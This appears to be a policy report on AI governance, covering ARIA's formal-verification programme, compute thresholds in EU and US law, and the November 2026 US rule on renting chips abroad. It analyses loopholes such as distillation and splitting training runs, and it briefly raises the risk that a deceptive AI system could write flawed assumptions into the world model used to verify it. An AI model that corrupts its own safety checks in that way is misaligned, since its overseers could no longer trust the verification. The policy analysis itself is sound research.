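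ARIA had already relaxed its technical requirements in 2024 to accept some estimates that are guaranteed to be correct only in the limit, as well as strict bounds. This lowered the minimum to level 7 on the verifier scale, one level below where Dalrymple and colleagues place strong guarantees.

In April 2025, nine British teams had funding to develop safety guarantees for particular applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). That November, ARIA abandoned the programme's machine-learning phase shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations, and that he expected ordinary progress to soon provide many of the capabilities the phase was meant to develop. He had already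 considered it more likely than not that he would select no team. ARIA moved the phase's £18 million to open-source tools for writing specifications and checking proofs.

ARIA expected general-purpose models to become good at using its tools, so this decision was not an admission that verification had failed. Its later decision to cancel a planned round of funding for physical applications better illustrates the limits of gatekeepers. According to ARIA's programme page, these projects were supposed to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. The plan relied on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA says the pace of progress has falsified. A safer way to use a dangerous model offers much less protection if people can also use the model directly.

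Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann judges that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and leaves more complicated physical systems until the tools mature. Existing application projects continue to their scheduled end.

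The new cybersecurity projects test proofs against real attackers. In each eight-week cycle, a team spends six weeks building and verifying a piece of software, then an independent red team spends a week trying to break it. The final week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The design is sensible because a red team can find harms that the specification omitted and assumptions that fail in practice, which a proof checker will not detect. ARIA has funded eight projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The whole programme ends in late 2027.

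### The dispute over modelling the world

Ammann's 2025 article responds mainly to two critics: Andrew Dickson, who wrote a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

Dickson stresses the difference between software and its physical effects. Engineers used formal methods to check the design of a computer that helped NASA's Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails. Living things are much harder to model than a spacecraft. Google researchers produced 1.4 petabytes of data when they mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. Hatfield-Dodds says proposals to verify the safety of DNA sequences would require something like a thousand years of progress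 in microbiology.

Dickson also doubts that anyone can specify some of the relevant harms. A chatbot's answer might end up in a private email or a political speech, and its developer cannot know whose beliefs to model. Misinformation is also difficult to define, because a genuine photograph can mislead people if it appears out of context.

Ammann replies that a world model can support a guarantee without being precise. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Likewise, she argues, showing that a virus cannot infect people does not require simulating a whole body. It would be enough to check whether any pairing of a protein in the virus with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus in. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that it is beyond current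 capabilities.

In principle, her answer removes the need for whole-body simulation, but it does so by replacing "harmful" with "able to enter human cells". Dickson notes that someone could also use gene editing to insert harmful DNA directly into a cell, and the check on viral proteins would not cover that.

A model can also be too cautious to be useful. A model of the power grid that allowed every line to fail at once would cover everything that could happen, but no controller would pass verification against it. One commenter on Ammann's article, who had attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, called the approach "vaporware" and considered it absurd to claim that anyone can build models that are both sound and useful. Another commenter thought this unfair, since the paper was less than a year old and ARIA was funding projects that would test it. ARIA has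 since cancelled some of the most relevant tests, so whether such models can be built for physical systems remains largely open.

Ammann limits her claims to non-chaotic domains that scientists understand well. Power grids and supply chains qualify because the behaviour of many people often averages out, even when one person's is unpredictable. She does not promise perfect safety. Martínez Suñé, who now leads science and technology for ARIA's programme, made the same point in reply to Dickson.

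Short verification periods make the problem easier too. Ammann describes a design with an advanced controller and a simpler, more conservative backup. Before each action, the verifier looks at least two steps ahead, and the backup takes over if the system is about to leave the range from which the backup could return it to safety. Over two steps, even a world model with the grid example's error rate of one in ten thousand gives a lower bound on safety of 99.98 per cent.

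The chances of error still accumulate over a year, but if each period is short, monitoring can reveal a bad model before the next decision. This works for a grid with a reliable backup controller, but not for the release of a virus, which a backup controller can't undo.

The defenders also expect AI to reduce the work. Ammann noted in early 2025 that success on miniF2F, a benchmark for automated theorem proving, had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in a year. She does not want AI to do all the modelling, since a mistaken or deceptive system could write flawed assumptions into the world model. People would still have to audit the models and specifications. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, this human review is likely to become the main constraint, and ARIA is funding tools to speed it up.

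The two sides disagree less about general-purpose models than the argument might suggest. Dickson expects formal verification to keep improving cars and drones, and Ammann does not claim that it can make a chatbot safe. The commenter who used the word "vaporware" complained that advocates cite narrow, well-understood domains to defend feasibility, but cite the dangers of advanced AI to explain why guarantees matter. This is a fair criticism of any plan that relies on guarantees alone. Ammann's best answer is that narrow guarantees can protect critical infrastructure from people who misuse general-purpose models, but that does not make the models safe.

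### What controls have to cover for now

Controls therefore have to treat general-purpose models as systems without guarantees. A verified firewall may block some of such a model's attacks, and a gatekeeper may make the model safe to use on a particular power grid, but neither limits what it can do elsewhere. Regulators cannot just wait for better proofs, because the missing part is often a specification of harm or a sound model of people and biology.

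The controls also have to last for an unknown length of time. Dalrymple's figure of 13 years was a hope rather than a forecast, and ARIA's programme will end long before then. Faster progress in AI might shorten the wait by making proofs and models easier to produce, but it also brings more dangerous systems sooner. A government that plans controls for a fixed period would need to decide what happens if that period ends without a guarantee.

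Guarantees for ordinary software can already help protect controls on AI. ARIA's call lists network defences and the software that runs AI models among its targets. If developers can verify these components, attackers will find it harder to steal closed weights or take over the servers that enforce access rules. For the next few years, formal verification may contribute more by making these controls harder to break than by showing that any general-purpose model is safe enough not to need them.

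## Compute thresholds and which training runs they catch

Several laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies, to select which general-purpose models to regulate. A developer can estimate a model's training computation before training starts, and a very large training run is hard to hide. But the threshold is a poor guide to how dangerous a finished model is, and several common techniques make a model more capable without adding much to the computation counted.

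### Why regulators count computation

Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs to AI development, and the trained model itself, on four properties that make something easier to govern. Only compute scores highly on all four.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable by outsiders | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
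| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated among few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Compute is detectable because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Microsoft's Iowa data centre, of the type that trained GPT-4, probably had a capacity above 100 megawatts, and by one estimate only about 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023. Compute is also quantifiable, because anyone can count chips and look up their speed. Talent is much harder to measure, since a researcher's citation count is a poor guide to what they could build. Civil liberties also rightly limit how far governments can control researchers' work.

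An outsider can roughly estimate a training run's compute without seeing the developer's data or code. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an older interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Heim says that a cloud provider has to know how many chips a customer used, and for how many hours, to calculate the bill. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. A customer who rents 1,000 of them for ten weeks can therefore use at most about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations.

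Crossing a compute threshold triggers further duties, whereas a cap, such as the one Keep the Future Human proposes, forbids using any more compute. Heim and Koessler describe a threshold as an initial filter that should lead to notification and closer scrutiny. It does not measure danger, and tests of the model's capabilities should then help decide which safety measures it needs. They also think the filter should let regulators see who is training large models and make those developers spend enough on understanding the risks.

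### Estimating a training run

The standard estimate of a language model's training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (mostly weights) and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) processed during training. For each token, the network uses each weight in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how each weight should change takes about four more operations.

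A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations is 20 per cent above the EU's main threshold of 10²⁵. At full speed, 10,000 A100 chips would need a little over six weeks to perform that many.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use compute partly because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. A developer can't avoid the threshold by training a smaller model on proportionally more data. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens still takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

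The formula can also estimate the number of training tokens from a model's compute and parameter count. Austria's regulator RTR put the training compute of Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Digital Magazin's *Neu*. For a model with 405 billion parameters, this implies about 15.6 trillion tokens.

Heim and Koessler note that no standard method exists for measuring training compute. They don't consider the details critical, because the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a model far above the threshold, but a 20 per cent error would determine whether the model in the example has to comply.

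### What the laws require

Two compute thresholds apply under the EU AI Act. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and can significantly affect the EU market. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk. The amendments that took effect in July 2026 did not suspend the obligations for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

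California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. New York took its definition almost word for word from California when it amended the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

| Law | Threshold | Disclosure | Assessment | Prior permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
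| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission; report serious incidents | Evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks | No |
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report; report critical incidents within 15 days | Large developers follow their own published risk framework and summarise the results | No |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report; report critical incidents within 72 hours | As in SB 53 | No, but large developers must register |

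The EU imposes the strictest duties of the three. Since August 2026, the Commission has also had the power to evaluate models and restrict their market access (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), but developers do not need its approval to start training.

The two state laws leave much of the assessment to the companies. Under AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, a large developer must write, publish and follow its own framework, which includes the capability levels it regards as potentially catastrophic. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

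New York comes closest to requiring permission. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but no evidence of safety. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, which is small for a company of that size. The original RAISE Act also prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required a yearly independent audit. According to Cooley, the amendment removed both provisions.

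### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation. If they improve efficiency threefold in a year, matching the 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP model will take only 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The new model would fall below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, although it would be just as capable and presumably just as dangerous. Because the original model was only slightly above the threshold, any efficiency improvement greater than 1.2-fold would be enough to bring the new one below it. If efficiency kept improving threefold each year, matching a 10²⁶ FLOP model would take less than 10²⁵ FLOP after about 2.1 years.

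Estimates of the real rate differ widely. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Heim says that the trends that reduce the need for compute had been slower than the growth of training compute, which doubled every six months, so the improvement was less than fourfold a year. The interview's introduction expects that in a decade or two a home computer might be able to do training that once required an AI supercomputer. If the original run took 10²⁵ FLOP and the home computer performs 10¹⁴ operations a second for a month, the gap is roughly 40,000-fold. Closing it would require a 2.9-fold improvement each year over ten years, or 1.7-fold over 20.

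If better algorithms supplied all of this improvement, a training run below the EU threshold could match the 10²⁶ FLOP model after two to four and a half years. Faster home computers would supply part of it, so algorithms alone would take longer. Even at the slower rate, a threshold that lawmakers chose in 2023 looks outdated.

Leading companies mostly use efficiency gains to build better models, so their newest models stay above the compute threshold, while models that match last year's capabilities using less compute fall below it. SB 53's findings state that models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need further legislation.

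The EU threshold catches more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* in April that observers expected tens of models to exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

### Training after the main run

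Most training computation has traditionally gone into pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge general dataset. The developer then fine-tunes the model on selected examples and often applies reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt tasks and strengthens the behaviour that scores well.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute towards a threshold. They argue that the known relationships between compute and performance are based on pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent to the total, and that developers fine-tune the same model so many times that regulators could not keep measuring the compute used. In the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, fine-tuning added about 14 per cent.

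All three laws also count later training. This looks like the better choice if developers spend heavily on reinforcement learning. A model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training and 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning exceeds the American threshold, but a count of pre-training alone would miss it. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. So even a complete FLOP count can understate the effect of later training.

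Responsibility is less clear when one company modifies another's model. In the EU, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For the 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP model, that is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ordinary fine-tuning would stay far below this, even if it removed the model's safety training.

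The American definitions may have a different gap. Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another trains it further with 2 × 10²⁵. The total passes 10²⁶, so the result is a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. Read literally, this definition may cover neither company. Cooley advises companies that materially modify frontier models to check whether the law applies to them.

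### Computation while the model is running

A developer can also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer before it responds. Producing one token takes about 2N operations, so the 200-billion-parameter model uses 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, while one with a million tokens of reasoning takes 4 × 10¹⁷. Neither answer adds to the training total, so a developer could train a model just below the threshold and make up some of the lost performance with longer reasoning.

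No simple correction to the FLOP count would solve this. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives an illustrative rate for converting between training and inference compute, but warns that the rate can vary by task. The user may also decide how long the model reasons, well after the developer has reported its training compute. The cap in *Keep the Future Human* would count the computation behind each output, which accounts for longer reasoning but requires someone to measure how people use the model.

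### Learning from a larger model

Distillation creates a bigger gap between capability and computation. Suppose a developer has a teacher model with a trillion parameters that took far more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Generating a trillion tokens of answers with it takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a student model with 100 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, including those answers, takes another 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

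Heim and Koessler quote a recital of the EU AI Act that counts the compute used to generate synthetic data towards a model's total. Even with this included, the student model's total is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU threshold, because the count excludes the teacher's own training. How closely the student matches the teacher's abilities depends on the task.

The original RAISE Act would have covered many such student models. It applied to models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The original bill, as published by the New York State Senate, defined distillation as training a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities", so a regulator would have had to compare the two models to know whether the rule applied. The amendment dropped distillation from the definition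 and kept only the 10²⁶ threshold. This simplified the law but removed the only provision in these three laws aimed directly at distilled models.

### Many sites and small models

Splitting a training run among several data centres does not change its legal status, because the thresholds apply to the total for the model, but it does make the run harder to detect. If a developer divides the 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP run equally among 20 cloud providers, each sees 6 × 10²³ FLOP and has no reason to suspect a run above the EU threshold. Checks on customers' identities could help to connect the developer's accounts. Heim suggests a registry of everyone with more than 5,000 chips, but a developer with 4,000 chips at each of five sites would appear in it only if someone added up the chips across sites.

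Sastry and colleagues explain that developers usually put their chips close together because communication over long distances makes training less efficient. This discourages companies that want to train a model cheaply from splitting the work, but someone trying to avoid attention may accept the inefficiency. For now, the thresholds rely largely on developers reporting honestly.

Small specialised models pose the opposite problem, since they may be dangerous without any large training run. The EU guidelines exclude a model that can only play chess, transcribe speech or predict the weather, even if it was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. This is reasonable for those models, but the same logic could exclude a specialised model for designing pathogens or breaking into computers. The American laws also apply only to general-purpose models trained on broad data. Heim and Koessler discuss separate thresholds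 for particular domains and expect other regulation to cover some low-compute risks.

### Moving the line

The obvious way to account for better algorithms is to change the threshold regularly. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose regular reviews and continuing assessment by regulators and experts. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, beginning by January 2027, though the department cannot make the changes itself.

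It is unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. If its purpose is to catch everything at least as capable as a 10²⁵ FLOP model is today, it should fall as algorithms improve. With a threefold improvement in efficiency each year, it would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP after three years, not far above the EU's line for any general-purpose model. If its purpose is to catch the frontier, it should rise with the compute used in the largest training runs. If that compute grows fourfold a year, the threshold would reach 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP over the same period, about 1,700 times the threshold under the first rule.

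Heim and Koessler note that lowering the threshold brings in more developers with fewer resources, which makes compliance and supervision expensive. They say raising it makes sense if experience shows that models just above the line are fairly safe, or if society has become better at withstanding attacks. California instructs the department to keep the definition aimed at the newest models. That is the wrong target for anyone worried about what a model can do, unless defences improve as quickly as dangerous capabilities spread.

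### Adding other triggers

Regulators could test capabilities directly. A test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon is a much better measure of risk than a FLOP count. It also catches distilled models and models that reason for longer, if the testers give them enough time. But nobody can run the test before the model exists, and it costs much more than estimating training compute. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute to select models for testing and use the test results to decide what happens next.

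A regulator could also count users. Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025) propose a "reach" trigger, under which providers above certain reporting thresholds would disclose how widely people use their models. This would catch a modest model that millions of people depend on but miss a dangerous one with few users, and usage figures would be available only after release.

A company's size is easier to check. A revenue test spares small firms, but revenue is a strange measure when AI companies can raise billions before they sell much. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and $100 million in revenue could train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Under either state law, it would have to publish a basic transparency report and report critical incidents, but not write a risk framework or summarise its risk assessments. New York's civil penalties for failures to report apply only to large developers.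 The original RAISE Act counted a company's spending on compute instead of its revenue, so it would have covered this start-up.

The European think tank CERRE (2025) criticises the EU's one-dimensional thresholds as a shift away from the Act's technologically neutral approach. Combining several triggers would answer part of this criticism. A sensible rule would cover a model if it passes the compute threshold, is distilled from one that does, or shows a dangerous capability in tests. The extra triggers would help only if someone finds the models to test, and developers don't have to announce models below the threshold.

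### What a safety guarantee would change

Under current laws, a developer that crosses a compute threshold must give the regulator information and, in the EU, must also work to reduce risks. A regime based on guarantees would add restrictions that the developer could get lifted by providing evidence of safety. Heim and Koessler allow for precautions based on compute alone, provided that regulators can lift them if they prove unnecessary.

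For the 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP model, this could begin with a notification when the developer commits resources to pre-training, the point that Erben and colleagues propose. The developer would then have to protect the weights and keep the model away from critical systems until it could show that a particular use was safe. A certificate for a gatekeeper on a power grid would lift the restriction for that grid only. Nobody can yet produce a guarantee for a whole model, so a rule that demanded one would in practice turn the threshold into a cap.

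Compute is also the wrong trigger for many of the systems that can have guarantees. Suppose a learned controller for the power grid has 10 million weights and is trained on a billion examples. If the same formula roughly applies, training takes 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, more than 100 million times below the EU line. A mistake by this controller could still black out a region. Whether it must have a guarantee should therefore depend on the grid it controls, not on its training compute. Heim and Koessler similarly argue that most AI rules should not depend on training compute.

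That leaves dangerous general-purpose models below the threshold. The Commission can designate one if it learns that the model exists, but the definitions in the two state laws don't allow this. Otherwise, protection has to come from defences at the places where a model could do damage, or from controls on who can use it.

These models will probably become more common while researchers work on guarantees. If efficiency improved 1.7-fold a year for the 13 years in Dalrymple's hopeful scenario, matching the performance of a model trained today with 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 10²² FLOP, which a single A100 could perform in roughly a year. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the same chip would need less than six hours. Neither trend is likely to continue so steadily, but even at the slower rate, a small company could train such a model well before the 13 years were over.

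## Customer checks and export licences for chips and rented computing

Training thresholds rely largely on developers to report their own runs. Companies that sell chips or rent out computing power could be a second source of information, because they know who their customers are and roughly how much each one buys. They can also refuse customers. The US export rule of November 2026 requires many of them to find out who will ultimately use their chips.

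### What a cloud provider can see

Governments already make some private companies check their customers. Airlines verify passengers' identities and refuse boarding after certain violations, and banks keep records to prevent money laundering. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose a similar role for cloud providers, which would:

- protect the models and data on their machines from theft and attack;
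- keep records of how much computing power each customer uses;
- verify customers' identities and some properties of what they run;
- limit or cut off customers who break the rules.

Laws would decide separately what the provider has to report to the government.

Providers can do much of this without access to a customer's code or data, because they already have billing records and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably use this information to estimate how much computation a customer has used and whether it was for training or inference. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, whereas demand for inference rises and falls with the number of users.

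A provider can work out only an upper limit on a training run's computation from the customer's bill, because chips spend much of the run waiting for data. At full speed, 5,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip widely used for AI training, would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 60 days. At 40 per cent of full speed, they would perform 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, barely above the EU threshold. The provider would need data on how busy the chips were to know whether the run had crossed that threshold.

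Finding out what the customer is training is much harder. According to Heim and colleagues, a provider cannot currently verify what type of data a model was trained on, or whether the developer ran a particular safety evaluation, without direct access to the customer's code and data. They hope that confidential computing, which uses secure hardware to process data that even the machine's owner can't read, will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. Customers might also disguise a training run as other work, and nobody can reliably prevent this yet.

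Many leading developers own their data centres or have an exclusive partnership with a provider. Heim and colleagues would therefore give a developer's own computing division the same duties as any other provider. But a company has little reason to report itself, so a regulator would need to inspect it. Heim and colleagues criticise existing laws for lacking practical tools such as random inspections.

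The United States started to build part of this system under President Biden, whose Executive Order 14110 called for cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to American customers developing frontier models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the current American checks come from export law.

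### How Chinese companies rented chips they could not buy

Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a US licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. Crowell & Moring (2026) report that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, confirmed this requirement in May 2026. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers.

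The Biden administration tried to close this gap in January 2025 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for 18 countries, and it controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. The control on weights also applied indirectly to cloud computing. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) explains that the rule presumed certain cloud services would lead to an unauthorised export of controlled weights. A provider that trained a model for a Chinese company might have needed a licence, because the customer would end up with the weights.

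BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It warned suppliers to treat the training of models for Chinese companies as a sign of possible military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). But for the next 18 months, Chinese companies could apparently rent American chips abroad without a licence.

### The November 2026 rule

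The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the earlier rule, including its control on weights. It restricts the supply of chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre provides, or will provide, these companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".

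A company's ultimate parent also counts, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company is treated like its parent. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers customers that train or provide models for restricted companies. If a Thai company rents chips to train a model for a Chinese client, the supplier has to count those chips too.

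### What 12 million units can do

Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance is about 15,800. The limit of 12 million therefore equals about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's estimate of about 750.

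Together, these chips can perform 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second at full speed. If they achieve 40 per cent of this, they deliver 3 × 10¹⁷, and the time they need to reach the EU threshold is

10²⁵ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 386 days.

Reaching the American threshold of 10²⁶ would take more than ten years. A developer could halve these times by training with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast, but a run that only just reaches the EU threshold would still take 193 days. So a company that stays below the limit can't realistically train a frontier model.

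The AI Diffusion Rule was less strict for small buyers. According to Export Compliance Daily, it let suppliers send one recipient chips totalling up to 26.9 million units of processing performance a year without a licence, unless the recipient was in an arms-embargoed country. That is about 1,700 H100s a year, or 5,100 after three years.

The new limit does much less to stop someone from running a model that already exists. The 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier example uses 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so even at a tenth of their full speed, 758 H100s could generate about 16 billion tokens a day. Anyone who obtained the weights of a dangerous model could run many copies for many users without reaching the limit.

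### Linked data centres and unanswered questions

Sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole count as "linked data centers", so splitting the chips among them does not avoid the rule. If a Chinese company split the 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP run among 20 providers, as in the earlier example, data centres just below the limit could finish it in about 23 days. The sites would probably count as linked, with a total of almost 240 million units, but a provider would have to ask what the customer was doing elsewhere to know this.

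It is less clear how to apply the limit when a data centre has several customers. National Law Review (2026) describes it as a limit on access for "a company", whereas WilmerHale describes it as a total for all the restricted companies that a data centre serves. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rented 100 H100s, the data centre would be below the limit on the first reading and above it on the second.

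A licence requirement that applies only to suppliers with "knowledge" of a prohibited use could encourage them not to ask how their chips will be used. BIS has tried to prevent this. According to Katten and WilmerHale, it presumes that a supplier knows of a prohibited use if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers. Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If they ship without a licence, they must warn the data centre that it may need authorisation for a later change of use.

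The duty also applies to whoever holds the chips after the sale. According to WilmerHale, an operator may need a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips, and foreign data centres run by American companies are not exempt.

BIS gave data centres that were already providing this much computing power to restricted companies 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. It gave suppliers 30 days to complete shipments already on their way. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to the information they now need about their customers' customers.

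Under a separate requirement, suppliers need a licence to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. This applies whatever the chips are for, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, in which case the supplier instead sends BIS a monthly report of what it shipped and to whom. Chips going to about 40 other countries already needed a licence, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Holland & Knight also list a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved companies.

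### Identity instead of safety

Suppose a Chinese hospital group rents 1,000 H100s from a data centre in Norway to develop software that reads X-rays, and a German start-up rents 50,000 from the same data centre to train a general-purpose model without any safety testing. The supplier needs a licence only because of the hospital group.

A company's nationality is relevant to part of what BIS wants to prevent, because BIS worries that China and other restricted countries will use AI to develop weapons, spy on computer networks and spread disinformation. But nationality has little to do with whether a developer will lose control of its model or release one that criminals can misuse. The rule also applies only to exports and transfers abroad, so it does nothing about an American company that trains a dangerous model at home.

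In one case, the need for a licence depends on the type of system. Suppliers do not need one for a data centre that serves restricted companies only with "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products in an online shop, provided that they report the arrangement to BIS. The exemption excludes anything that generates new content. BIS justifies the exemption by saying that recommender systems do not pose the same threat to national security. It judges the category as a whole, and nobody has to provide evidence that a particular system is safe.

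### A safety certificate as a licence condition

Because BIS reviews applications case by case, it could ask for such evidence. It has already asked for technical evidence about chips. In January 2026, BIS began to consider licences for exports of the Nvidia H200 and similar chips to China if the exports met certain security requirements (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). One condition in the rule was that an independent party in the United States had to test the chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The tests measure the chips' performance, not the safety of anything the buyer will run on them.

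A licence to rent computing power could also require a safety certificate. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could check whether a frontier system has a licence or certification before customers deploy it, and refuse to run it if it has neither. An approved verifier would sign a certificate containing a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The certificate would also state the specification, the world model and the permitted use. Before running the system, the provider would calculate the fingerprint of the customer's weights and compare it with the one on the certificate.

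| Question | Could the cloud provider check? |
|---|---|
| Is the certificate genuine and still valid? | Yes, from the verifier's signature and a list of withdrawn certificates |
| Does it cover these weights? | Yes, when the customer loads them; a customer with full control of the machines could replace them later |
| Is the proof correct? | Yes, if a program can check it and the customer hands over the proof and the weights |
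| Does the world model match reality? | No |
| Does every action go through the gatekeeper? | Only for connections on the provider's own machines |
| Who will use the results? | Partly, from customer checks and the contract |

A company that sells chips outright could check much less, because it cannot observe the machines after delivery. It would have to trust the data centre's records, unless the chips themselves could enforce the condition.

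A more serious difficulty is that a developer needs a training licence before the system exists, but a certificate describes a finished system. BIS could license training on condition that the developer protects the weights, and require a certificate only when the developer wants to rent chips to run the model. This would ban running general-purpose models on rented chips, because they cannot yet get certificates.

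Systems that might qualify for a certificate usually need too little computing power to require a licence. For example, a cluster at the BIS limit could train the power-grid controller in a fifth of a second. So at present, very few systems would both need a licence and be able to meet the condition.

### Smuggling and shell companies

Someone who can't get a licence may try to smuggle the chips. Computer makers typically put eight H100s in a server, so a cluster at the BIS limit needs only about 95 servers. It would draw roughly one megawatt, a hundredth of what the data centres that trained GPT-4-class models needed. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Import records would help inspectors notice missing chips, but power figures alone probably wouldn't reveal such a small cluster.

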